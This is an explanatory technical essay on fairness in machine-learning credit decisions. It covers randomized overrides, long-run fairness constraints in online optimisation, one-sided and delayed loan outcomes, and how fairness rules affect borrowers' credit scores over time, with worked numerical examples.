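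Some philosophers and computer scientists think that chance can make a decision fairer. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that when there isn't enough of a good for everyone with a claim to it, people with weaker claims should still have some chance of getting it. But Broome also requires that people with stronger claims have better chances. An energy shield only partly meets this second condition. An approved applicant always has a better chance than a refused one of the same sex, but all refused women have the same 23% chance, however strong their claims. Refused men have no chance, which breaks the first condition. The argument is also about scarcity, so it has little force for a lender that can fund every good application.

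The lender could fix much of this by making the flip probability depend on the score. The long-run gap depends only on the average flip probability in each group, so the lender can spread the flips within a group however it likes. Suppose approved men's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If the flip probability falls steadily from 0.46 at a score of 0.5 to zero at 1, the average is still 0.23 and men's approval rate is still 54%. But the man with 0.95 now has about a 5% risk of losing his loan, compared with 45% for the man with 0.51. The lender would have to update these probabilities as the classifier's scores changed.

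Taken to its conclusion, this removes chance. The lender would refuse the lowest-scoring 23% of approved men and approve the highest-scoring 23% of refused women. For men, this is the same as raising the boundary to about 0.62. This way of choosing overrides is hard to improve on if the scores are informative.

Randomness makes more sense when small differences in scores mean little. Research funders increasingly use lotteries to spare their panels from arguing over nearly equal proposals. But Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that under existing lotteries, a one-point change in one review could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose making that chance rise linearly with the score, from 0 to 1. Their method chooses a fixed number of winners from a complete list of candidates, so a lender that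 decides on people as they arrive could use the same principle but would need a different procedure.

Random flips that ignore the score are easiest to defend when the lender buys a classifier that outputs only "approve" or "refuse". Even then, the lender should make one random draw per person and keep the result. Otherwise, a woman whom the classifier refuses each time could apply three times and have a 54% chance of getting a loan, compared with 23% for a refused woman who applied only once.

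## Fairness as a long-run constraint in online optimisation

Shields leave the classifier as it is and change its decisions afterwards. A lender can also write the fairness limit into the problem that the classifier solves as it learns. This approach comes from online convex optimisation, the mathematics of making a series of choices without knowing what comes next. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, developed a method for problems whose constraints must hold in the long run but not in every round. They were trying to save computing time rather than make decisions fairer, because forcing every new solution to meet a complicated constraint takes a lot of computing.

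### Regret and violation

Suppose the lender handles applicants in rounds of 100. In round t it chooses a model x_t, decides on the applicants, and then learns its loss f_t(x_t), which measures its mistakes. After T rounds:

regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(x*)

Here x* is the best single model, chosen in hindsight, that meets the constraint g(x) ≤ 0. For a tolerance of 0.05, g is the gap minus 0.05, and:

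total violation = Σ g(x_t)

The aim is for both totals to grow more slowly than T, so that their averages per round shrink towards zero. The lender then ends up nearly as accurate as the best fair model, and its average gap comes within the tolerance. Each round needs several applicants because a gap between groups can't be measured from one.

This average counts every round equally, while the cumulative gap pools all applicants. The two agree if every round has the same numbers of men and women. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, show how far the pooled gap can stray otherwise. If every round's gap is within ε, then:

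pooled gap ≤ ε + Δ × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

where p is the overall share of men, Δ is the largest difference between p and the share in any round, and R is the highest approval rate of either group in any round. In the earlier example of January and June lending, both monthly gaps were zero, p was 0.5, Δ was 0.1 and R was 0.4. The formula allows a pooled gap of up to 0.16, and the actual gap was 0.04.

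### Why a fixed slack lets violation grow

A rule that permits a gap of κ in every round lets the total rise to κT over T rounds. Du and colleagues saw this growth in a simulated electricity market where two groups of sites traded power. Total unfairness rose in a straight line over 200 rounds when they capped it in each round, but grew more slowly under their long-run method.

One remedy is to use a smaller slack for longer streams. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) uses a slack of T^(−1/3) over T rounds, which adds at most T^(2/3) to the total. For 10,000 rounds, the slack is 0.046 and adds at most 464. For a million rounds, it is 0.01 and adds at most 10,000, which is a larger total but a smaller average per round.

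### A multiplier that rises with the gap

Mahdavi and colleagues use a primal-dual algorithm, which updates the model (the primal part) and a price for breaking the constraint (the dual part) together. The price is the multiplier λ, and it enters the objective like this:

L(x, λ) = f_t(x) + λg(x) − (δη/2)λ²

After each round, the algorithm makes two updates, where η is the step size and δ is a constant:

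model: x ← x − η(∇f_t(x) + λ∇g(x))

multiplier: λ ← max{0, λ + η(g(x) − δηλ)}

The model takes a gradient step, a small move in the direction that most reduces its loss plus λ times the violation. The multiplier λ rises when the gap exceeds the tolerance and falls when the gap is smaller. The δ term stops λ from growing so large that the model's updates become unstable. Du and colleagues use two multipliers, one for gaps against each group, so their method protects men as well as women.

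### From a multiplier to two boundaries

The effect of the multiplier is easiest to see if each score p is an accurate probability of repayment. Approving an applicant is then correct with probability p and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p. Approval therefore adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Under statistical parity, the lender maximises:

accuracy − λ × (men's approval rate − women's approval rate)

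Among N applicants, half of them men, approving one more man changes accuracy by (2p − 1)/N and raises the gap by 2/N. Approving one more woman lowers the gap by 2/N. The lender should therefore approve:

a man if 2p − 1 ≥ 2λ, or p ≥ 0.5 + λ

a woman if 2p − 1 ≥ −2λ, or p ≥ 0.5 − λ

A multiplier of 0.05 moves the decision boundary to 0.55 for men and 0.45 for women, whereas FABBOO would lower only the women's boundary.

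If the groups differ in size, each boundary moves by λ divided by twice the group's share of applicants. When 20% of applicants are women, the same multiplier gives boundaries of 0.53 for men and 0.375 for women. The smaller group's boundary moves further because each decision has more effect on its approval rate.

Equal opportunity gives smaller shifts here. A decision affects the equal opportunity gap only if the person repays, so its expected effect is proportional to p. The men's boundary becomes 1/(2 − λ/s) and the women's 1/(2 + λ/s), where s is the share of all applicants who belong to that group and repay. If the groups are equal in size and 80% of each repays, s is 0.4 and the boundaries are 0.53 for men and 0.47 for women.

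### How the multiplier settles

Suppose the gap is 0.10 when both boundaries are 0.5, and each increase of 0.01 in the multiplier narrows it by 0.02. The lender wants exact parity and uses a step size of 0.1. Leaving out the stabilising term, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Round | Multiplier | Men's boundary | Women's boundary | Gap in this round | Total of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
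| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.041 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.013 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.49 |

The total levels off at 0.5. The multiplier is the step size times the total of past gaps, so the boundaries can stay at 0.55 and 0.45 only if the total stays at 0.5. The average gap falls towards zero, but women do not recover their early losses while the model remains biased. If an update then removed the bias, the boundaries would stay apart for a while, new decisions would favour women, and the total would return to zero.

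A larger step size leaves a smaller total but makes the boundaries less steady. With a step size of 0.9, the multiplier jumps from 0 to 0.09 after one round. The boundaries become 0.59 and 0.41, and the next gap is −0.08. With a step size above 1, each swing is larger than the one before.

A fixed penalty is simpler, but it can leave the constraint permanently unmet. If the lender held the multiplier at 0.02, the gap would be 0.06 in every round. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty weight, there are losses and a constraint for which either regret or violation grows in proportion to T.

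### The bounds in numbers

For their own algorithm, Mahdavi and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √T and violation no faster than T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the rates that appear in this literature translate as follows:

| Growth of the total | Average per round at T = 10,000 | Average per round at T = 1,000,000 | Rounds until the average is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 160,000 |
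| T^(2/3) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 8,000 |
| √T | 0.01 | 0.001 | 400 |
| T^(1/4) | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 55 |

A cumulative violation of order T^(3/4) still averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. A lender with a tolerance of 0.05 could therefore have an average gap of 0.15. If it received 1,000 applications a month and handled them in rounds of 100, it would take 83 years to reach round 10,000.

Constants in the bound can make the figure worse. With one constraint, and with the size of the model space and the steepness of the loss and the constraint all set to 1, the full theorem bounds the average violation at about 0.40. These are worst-case bounds, so the violation on an ordinary stream may be far smaller. In the example above, the total violation never exceeded 0.5.

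Mahdavi and colleagues also offer a version with no long-run violation, but its regret rises to order T^(3/4). It tightens the limit by an amount of order T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at 10,000 rounds. A lender with a tolerance of 0.05 would then have to aim for a gap of −0.05, and so favour women throughout.

Later algorithms have much better rates. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, report that Yu and Neely (2020) achieved regret of order √T and violation of order T^(1/4). The violation stays below a constant if Slater's condition holds, meaning some model meets the constraint with room to spare. The condition fails for a lender that demands exact parity, but it holds for one that tolerates a gap of 0.05, because approving everyone gives a gap of zero.

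Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, remove this requirement for constraints that vary at random from round to round. Expected regret is of order √T and expected violation is of order √T log T. The logarithm matters for short streams. The average violation per round is 0.09 at 10,000 rounds, hardly better than the original 0.1, but falls to 0.014 at a million.

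### Clipped violation

In all these totals except Yi and colleagues' own, rounds under the limit can cancel rounds over it. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the gap alternates between 0.15 and −0.05. The lender is over the limit by 0.10 in one round and under it by 0.10 in the next, so the total violation never exceeds 0.10, even though half of all rounds break the limit by a wide margin.

Yi and colleagues instead count only the excess:

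clipped violation = Σ max{0, g(x_t)}

For the alternating lender, this reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds. Their algorithm keeps clipped violation to order T^(1/4) and regret to order √T. A parameter c between 0 and 1 controls the trade-off, giving regret of order T^max(c, 1−c) and violation of order T^((1−c)/2). Again ignoring constants, raising c from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the violation at 10,000 rounds from 10 to 2.5 and raises the regret from 100 to about 1,600.

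Clipping suits a lender that thinks extra loans to women in June do not help the women it refused in January. A lender that wants to make up a past shortfall needs the signed total, because a clipped total can never fall.

Chance differences in approval rates also inflate the clipped total. With 50 men and 50 women per round, a fair lender that approved 29% of applicants would see a gap larger than 0.05, in one direction or the other, in more than half of rounds. If the lender used these observed rates, its clipped total would grow by about 0.03 per round even without bias. Yi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the constraint is a fixed function known in advance. The lender could meet that assumption by measuring each model's gap on a fixed reference population, but that gap might differ from the one among its real applicants.

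In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study the stricter case in which an unknown constraint must hold in every round. The learner must know some safe decisions at the outset. Approving everyone, for example, would satisfy a parity limit. They find that many of the difficulties disappear when the constraint only has to hold on average.

### Tests on fairness data

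Zhao, Chen and Thuraisingham (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning*, combine the multiplier with meta-learning, in which a system learns a starting model that it can adapt quickly to each new task. They divided the Bank Marketing data into 50 tasks by date and the Adult data into 41 by country of birth. The protected attributes were marital status and sex. The table shows results on the last task, where the ratio compares the two groups' rates of positive predictions and 1 is parity:

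| Method | Ratio, Bank | Accuracy, Bank | Ratio, Adult | Accuracy, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.09 | 52.1% | 0.05 | 51.2% |
| Original multiplier method | 0.36 | 52.4% | 0.41 | 52.3% |
| Multiplier with adaptive steps | 0.76 | 54.9% | 0.60 | 48.4% |
| Multiplier with clipping | 0.81 | 56.8% | 0.78 | 47.9% |
| Multiplier with meta-learning | 0.97 | 52.6% | 0.91 | 61.4% |

The fixed penalty did as badly as the theory suggests it can, and clipping helped. But the accuracies are poor. Predicting a low income for everyone would probably have beaten every method in the table, because about three-quarters of people in the full Adult data have low incomes. A result for the last task is also weak evidence about the whole record, which a long-run constraint is supposed to control. The theorem doesn't show that violation was low over the whole record either, because its bound is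 of order √(T log T), which at 50 tasks is an average of 0.28 per task, ignoring constants.

Total violation over the whole stream can also be small even if violation is high for a stretch after conditions change. *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (Zhao, Mi and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the violation in every interval of the stream. Its system trains several models on intervals of different lengths and combines them, giving more weight to those that have performed well. For an interval of τ rounds, violation is at most of order (τT log T)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds in the stream. With 10,000 rounds, this bound averages 0.02 per round over the whole stream and 0.10 over 1,000 rounds, but 0.55 over 100 rounds, so the guarantee is of little use for short intervals.

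The system was tested on New York police stops, moving from Brooklyn to Manhattan to Staten Island over 96 tasks. Methods designed for stable conditions reduced bias in Brooklyn but were less effective after the move. The new system was not the best at first, but it adapted, and its ratio between black and non-black people eventually passed 0.8. The reason it adapted is less clear. The models with the longest intervals gained the most weight, although Zhao and Mi's team had argued that models trained only on data from after a change would gain weight.

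Du and colleagues tested their two-multiplier method on the Adult data over 300 rounds. The total gap levelled off and oscillated around 3, an average of 0.01 per round. The loss was similar to that of a method that capped each round's gap at 0.04, which would allow a total of 12. The total also levels off in the worked example, where it has to stay above zero to keep the boundaries apart.

Their theorem bounds the total by order T^(2/3), which is 45 for 300 rounds, and the method's total was much lower. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this test, because it assumes that the gap is a convex function of the model's parameters, and the gap in a logistic model's average predictions generally isn't.

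Troxell and colleagues use a multiplier to adjust a model's scores after training. For each small batch, their algorithm searches for new scores that are close to the originals but have a smaller gap, and the multiplier sets how much weight the gap gets. They prove that the average size of the gap eventually comes within the tolerance. The average ignores the sign of each gap, so opposite biases can't cancel out. However, a batch with no women has no gap to correct, so very small batches remain a problem.

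### Smooth stand-ins for approval rates

All four fairness methods control a proxy for the approval rate, because the true rate changes in jumps as applicants cross the decision boundary and its gradient is usually zero. Du et al. and Troxell et al. use average scores. The two meta-learning methods use a measure of how strongly sex is associated with the model's output before any cut-off.

A stand-in can show no gap between groups even when the decisions are very unequal. Suppose every man scores 0.6, half the women score 0.9 and the other half score 0.3. The average score is 0.6 for both sexes, but at a boundary of 0.5 the lender approves all the men and only half the women. The guarantee holds for the average scores even though the approval rates differ by 0.50.

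The lender could avoid this by counting actual approvals and using the multiplier to set the boundaries at 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ, but the convex theorems would no longer apply. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) allows non-convex losses and constraints, as long as the lender has a low-regret algorithm for the underlying choice. Such algorithms exist for choosing from a fixed list, such as a list of boundary pairs.

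### Streams that rule out a guarantee

A lender's gap depends on who applies, so its constraint changes over time. If the changes can follow any pattern, mathematicians call the stream adversarial. Castiglioni and colleagues recount a 2009 proof by Mannor and others that, for such a stream, no algorithm can guarantee slow growth in both regret and violation if regret is measured against the best fixed model that meets the constraint on average.

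The lender has to act before it knows how the stream will end. Suppose the most accurate model disadvantages women in the first half of the stream. If the same model then favours women in the second half by enough to cancel this out, a lender that avoided it would have high regret. If nothing in the second half can offset the earlier disadvantage, a lender that used the model would have a large violation.

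Most researchers get round this by comparing the algorithm with an easier benchmark, a fixed model that meets the limit in every round. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) reports that algorithms can achieve regret of order √T against this benchmark, with violation of nearly the same order. The lender can always meet the limit by approving everyone, but a more useful model may not meet it in every round.

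Castiglioni and colleagues keep the harder comparison and guarantee only ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, where ρ is the margin by which the constraints can be met. For a limit of 0.05 on gaps in both directions, ρ is 0.05 and the guarantee is under 5% of the best reward. If rewards and constraints instead vary at random around stable averages, the same algorithm comes close to the best reward, and the lender would not need to know in advance that conditions were stable.

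### Combining fair predictors can produce an unfair one

In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) ask whether a learner can combine predictors that are each fair on their own without losing fairness or accuracy. With stored data this is easy, because the learner can find the best predictor and use it for everyone. In a stream, the learner has to switch between predictors as evidence arrives, and switching may affect the groups differently.

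A lender has two rules, one that approves everyone and one that refuses everyone. Both satisfy equalized odds. The lender follows whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far. The first 500 applicants are 300 people who default and 200 women who repay, in mixed order. The next 800, also in mixed order, are 300 women and 500 men, all of whom repay.

It refuses nearly everyone in the first part and about 100 more people before the other rule catches up. It makes about 300 mistakes, about as many as the better rule would have made alone. But it refuses about 238 of the 500 women who repay and only 62 of the 500 men who do.

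The lender might correct the imbalance in this stream by using applicants' sex, but Blum and colleagues prove that no such fix works in general. Under equalized odds, any algorithm that competes with the best predictor will discriminate on some streams, even if it knows everyone's group. Their proof for algorithms that ignore group membership uses only two predictors and two groups of equal size with equal numbers of each label, and the unfairness comes entirely from the order of the cases.

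The result is different if the lender wants equal overall error rates, counting both kinds of mistake together. The lender can then run a separate copy of a standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, for each group. Each copy does about as well as the best predictor in hindsight, and no better. That predictor has the same error rate for men and women, so the lender's error rates for the two groups are also about equal.

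Blum and colleagues also show that algorithms that adapt better to change can lose this property, because they may beat the best fixed predictor by a larger margin in one group than in the other. A lender facing drift may therefore have to choose between adapting quickly and keeping this property.

### The price of treating similar people alike

Long-run bounds also exist for individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly, but they can be much weaker. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies learners that see only the result of the action they choose. Over T rounds, regret has one part of order √T from ordinary learning and another from fairness, which is of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when the number of features, d, is at least 4. Ignoring constants, at 10,000 rounds the learning part is 100, while the fairness part is 464 with four features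 and about 3,600 with ten.

In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024), human auditors point out pairs of similar people whom the learner has treated differently. If the learner sees everyone's outcome, its regret over T rounds is of order √T and the number of fairness violations is of order T^(3/4). If it sees outcomes only for the people it approves, as a lender does, these rise to T^(2/3) and T^(5/6). Ignoring constant factors, over 10,000 rounds regret rises from 100 to about 464 and violations from 1,000 to about 2,150.

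## Missing labels and decisions that change later applicants

Most of the methods so far assume the lender learns the outcome of every application, but a real lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes. This makes the equal opportunity counters useless, because the lender approved everyone it knows to have repaid.

### Why the measured gap is always zero

In the first lending table, the lender approved 450 of the 500 men who would repay and 255 of the 300 women, a gap of 0.05. If it sees outcomes only for the people it approves, it never finds out about the other 50 men and 45 women. Its counters then give:

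450/450 − 255/255 = 1 − 1 = **0**

The result would be the same if the lender had approved only one woman. Predictive equality fails in the same way. Every known defaulter got a loan, so the refusal rate among known defaulters is zero for both groups. Only statistical parity still works, because it doesn't use outcomes.

FABBOO's boundary rule stops working too. Under equal opportunity, the measured gap never exceeds the tolerance, so the rule never adjusts the boundary. Under statistical parity, the rule can still calculate the shortfall, but its list of wrongly refused women is empty. The lender could rank all the refused women instead, but it still couldn't measure equal opportunity. The equal opportunity shields that Cano and colleagues built depend on the same labels, so they would detect no gap to correct.

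The model's training also suffers. If the model scores women in some line of work too low, the lender refuses them all, and no case that could correct the error enters the training data. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, warn that enforcing fairness on data collected this way can produce a classifier that is badly unfair to the whole population.

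### Approving a random share of refused applicants

The lender can recover the missing information by giving loans to a few of the people it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants in the same proportions as the table. Its classifier refuses 1,200 men and 1,200 women, and the lender approves a random 10% of them. It then counts each of these people ten times, to stand for the nine others who got no loan:

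| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier approves, repay | 4,500 | 2,550 |
| Lender approves at random | 120 | 120 |
| Approved at random, repay | 50 | 45 |
| Estimated repayers the classifier refuses | 500 | 450 |
| Estimated approval rate among repayers | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The estimated gap of 0.05 is correct for the classifier's recommendations. The gap in the lender's final decisions is 0.045, because the random loans go to a tenth of the repayers the classifier refuses.

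The boundary rule also works again. The shortfall is 3,000 × 0.90 − 2,550 = 150 women. Each of the 45 women on the list counts as ten, so the new boundary is the 15th-highest score.

The cost depends on how many random loans the lender makes. Here, as in the earlier FICO example, a default costs 4.6 times as much as the lender earns from a repaid loan:

| Random share | Extra defaults | Net cost, in repaid loans | Standard error of the gap from sampling |
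|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 57 | 0.072 |
| 5% | 73 | 283 | 0.032 |
| 10% | 145 | 566 | 0.022 |
| 20% | 290 | 1,131 | 0.014 |

At 10%, the lender gives up about an eighth of its profit and can only just distinguish a gap of 0.05 from zero. At 1%, the experiment costs little, but the error is larger than that gap.

A better design gives people just below the boundary a higher chance of approval than people far below it, and weights each person approved this way by one divided by that chance. Someone who had a 20% chance counts as five people, and someone who had a 2% chance counts as 50. This avoids many of the most likely defaults, but a single repayment by someone with a weight of 50 can noticeably change the estimate. Everyone must have some chance of approval, or the estimate will leave out part of the refused group.

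Random approval also raises an ethical problem, which Valdrighi and colleagues illustrate with a judge who grants bail on a coin flip. In lending, the main risk falls on the borrower. Of the 240 people who get random loans at the 10% rate, 145 default.

### A guarantee with one-sided labels

Bechavod and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps the gap small from the first applicant onwards, although it sees outcomes only for people it approves. They state their theorem for predictive equality and say that analogous results hold for equal opportunity. The algorithm has three steps:

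1. Approve everyone for a while. This treats both groups alike and reveals every outcome.
2. Use these outcomes to measure the gap of each candidate rule, and keep only rules whose gap is within the limit plus a small slack. A rule here is a classifier or a random mixture of two.
3. Choose among the remaining rules as applicants arrive, favouring those with fewer errors. Keep making a few random decisions, and weight the outcomes as above.

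With high probability, every rule the algorithm uses is within the limit plus the slack. Over T applicants, a longer first step reduces the slack but increases regret, which here means extra mistakes compared with the best rule that meets the limit exactly. The slack is of order T^(−α) and the regret of order T^(2α), for any α from 1/4 to 1/2. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

| α | Slack, 10,000 applicants | Regret, 10,000 applicants | Slack, 1,000,000 applicants | Regret, 1,000,000 applicants |
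|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 464 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

The last row allows a mistake on every applicant, so the regret guarantee is empty.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. They construct two populations so alike that telling them apart to within a gap of γ takes about 1/γ² applicants. An accurate rule that is fair in one population is unfair in the other. Until the lender knows which population it faces, it must mostly approve everyone or refuse everyone, and either policy leads to many wrong decisions.

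The constants matter for a real lender. With 1,000 candidate classifiers, a 1% risk of failure and a slack of 0.05, the logarithmic factor alone makes the first step last about 4,600 applicants. If 20% of applicants would default, the lender would have about 920 defaults during that step, compared with about 250 under its usual policy.

The theorem also assumes that applicants come from a fixed population. This lets it avoid the impossibility result of Blum and colleagues, which relied on an unfavourable order of arrival. But the fairness check uses only data from the first step, so after a slump the lender would be relying on evidence from the boom and would have to approve everyone again for a while.

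### What the counters show while labels are late

Even when the lender approves someone, it may wait two years for the outcome. It can leave unfinished loans out of the counters or treat them as repaid until they default.

Treating loans as repaid until they default distorts the gap in a predictable way. In the example with 10% random loans, nobody has defaulted at first, so everyone appears to be a repayer. The lender estimates that its classifier approves 4,800 of 6,000 such men and 2,800 of 4,000 such women, a gap of 0.10, which is the statistical parity gap. As defaults come in, the estimate falls towards 0.05. The lender might conclude that its treatment of women was improving even though nothing had changed.

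Leaving out unfinished loans avoids this error but makes the record outdated. Suppose 375 women who would repay apply each month, and a bad update lowers their approval rate by ten percentage points. With a 24-month delay, the lender would wrongly refuse another 900 women before the first complete outcomes arrived.

The lender should therefore use statistical parity as an early warning, and state the date up to which its equal opportunity figure is complete. It should also wait until all of a month's loans have had time to finish, then add them to the counters together. If it adds outcomes as they arrive and its random loans are shorter than its ordinary ones, the random loans finish first, and the lender overestimates how many repayers it refuses.

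### When equal approval rates help or harm borrowers

Labels can also change because of the lender's own decisions. A borrower who repays is a better prospect next time, while one who defaults is a worse one. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with credit scores. In their simulation, repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, a loan changes the score on average by:

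75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan therefore helps on average only if p is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment needs p to be at least 0.8. A loan to someone whose p is between these two values would, on average, help the borrower but lose the lender money.

Suppose women fall into five equal bands, with repayment chances of 95%, 85%, 70%, 40% and 20%. The lender approves the best bands first:

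| Women approved | Repayment chance of the last women approved | Average score change across all women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | +12.8 |
| 40% | 85% | +21.0 |
| 60% | 70% | +22.5 |
| 80% | 40% | +10.5 |
| 90% | 20% | **0** |
| 100% | 20% | −10.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 40% of women. If statistical parity raises this to 60%, women's average score rises more than it would without the rule. At 80% it still rises, but less than without the rule. At 90% it doesn't change, and above that it falls. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between the approval rate and the change in average score the outcome curve.

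The danger is greatest for a small group. Under statistical parity, a profit-maximising lender chooses the common approval rate that is most profitable across all applicants, so when women are few, the rate is close to the one it prefers for men. A method that makes up past losses increases the danger, because it must approve women at a higher rate than men for a time. In this example, women gain most when both groups are approved at 60%, but approving 80% of women during a catch-up period would more than halve that gain.

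Equal opportunity can also lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. It can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the lender already approves a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average score, provided that a default, relative to a repayment, affects the lender's profit more than the borrower's score. Such a lender may still leave most of the possible gain unrealised.

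They tested the model on 2003 FICO data for black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times the profit from a repaid loan, statistical parity lowered black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity did about as well for them as profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times that profit, the lender was so cautious that neither fairness rule lowered the average. Fairness rules are also more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, and such underestimation is often the reason for adopting them.

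The model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, and it covers only one round of lending. Under the model, random approvals would lower the scores of the 240 people in the earlier example by an average of 61 points.

### Simulations over many rounds

D'Amour and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to repeated decisions in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's lending result as showing that single-step analyses fail to predict long-term behaviour, even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. A rule that raises scores in the first round may therefore have a different effect by the hundredth.

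*Simulating Eutopia* presents a lending simulator in which a learning algorithm acts as the lender and the population responds to its decisions. When the algorithm's objective was equal opportunity, between a fifth and a quarter of each group never got a loan, and the disadvantaged group's access to credit declined over time. An objective based on people's outcomes after the decisions did better.

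Achieving fairness in the long run can require accepting inequality between groups at first. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) used FICO data to find policies under which the groups would eventually reach similar rates of lending and repayment. The groups reached similar rates within about 50 steps but differed greatly during the first 20. A cumulative monitor with a tight tolerance would have triggered a correction during those steps and perhaps stopped the policy from working.

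Parity may not last either. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two equal groups repeatedly diverge by chance alone and then converge again. If one group also has a very small advantage through its social connections, the gap can become permanent.

These results depend on assumptions about how people respond to decisions. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for running such simulations, describes its output as "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on the model of the environment. The simulations are good evidence that a rule can backfire but much weaker evidence about which rule a particular lender should choose.

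### What fairness costs the lender now and later

Two papers from 2026 study whether fairness is still expensive for lenders once borrowers' scores can change. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines the price of fairness as the share of profit a lender gives up to meet a fairness limit. The limit is on the difference in average scores after lending, so it concerns people's prospects rather than approval rates.

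In a single round, the fairness requirement can cost the lender nearly all of its profit. In a case modelled on their proof, every man is certain to repay, and a loan raises his score by 100 points. Women score one point lower, the lender breaks even on them, and a loan raises their scores by five points on average. If the groups' average scores must end up within five points of each other, the lender can approve only 9% of the men, even if it approves every woman, so it loses 91% of its profit. The lender can also lose a very large share of its profit when the two groups' scores are almost identical, if it refuses to make loans that lose money and lower borrowers' expected scores.

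Jabbari and Wang find that the profit a lender gives up for fairness can nearly disappear over many rounds. Their policy lends to people whose scores should rise on average, including some who lose the lender money at first. As these borrowers succeed, their scores approach the maximum and they become profitable. The early losses are finite, so they matter less as the lending continues. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap in average scores and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit.

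The proofs need strong assumptions, however. In one version, each success must cut the chance of default by at least two-thirds, and people with the highest score never default. Another version removes these conditions but requires many loans to each person before every score update, about 370 with the simulation's score changes and 100 rounds. The simulation did not satisfy the condition on default rates, which suggests that the policy can work under weaker assumptions than the proofs require. But the policy never lends to people whose scores a loan would lower on average, and the fairness limit has to be loose enough to allow for this.

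Valdrighi and colleagues study a lender that sets its decision boundaries using stored data and then lends to the population that results from them. They find that a fairer policy can cost the lender less. A first loan to a borrower at the break-even point makes no profit or loss on average. If she repays, her next loan should be profitable, and if she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time at no cost. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore be profitable in the long run.

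On FICO data, they assumed that a default cost five times the profit from a repaid loan and that a refusal lowered a person's score by 50 points. They varied the weight on fairness from 0 to 1, with the rest on the lender's own loss:

| Score gain from repayment | Score loss from default | Weights on fairness that were too low | Boundary for black applicants at the lowest adequate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
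| 37.5 | 150 | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 150 | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 150 | below 0.27 | about 550 |

The weight on fairness was too low if some higher weight would have benefited the lender or the worse-off group after deployment without hurting the other. With no weight on fairness, the decision boundary for black applicants was about 655.

The fairness goal in these results was to raise the approval rate of the worse-off group. When the goal was instead equal approval rates, with a score gain of 75, the policy also raised the boundary for white applicants, and the lender's loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. This is a reason to prefer corrections that only lower one group's boundary, as FABBOO does, over those that also raise the other's, provided the lender has enough money for the additional loans.

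### What a gap of zero leaves out

A lender can have a cumulative gap of zero while its decisions make the groups' credit scores diverge. Suppose it approves 80% of men and 80% of women. If nearly all the approved men repay but many of the approved women default, men's scores rise and women's fall. The next year, the lender must either refuse more women or approve women with an even lower chance of repaying.

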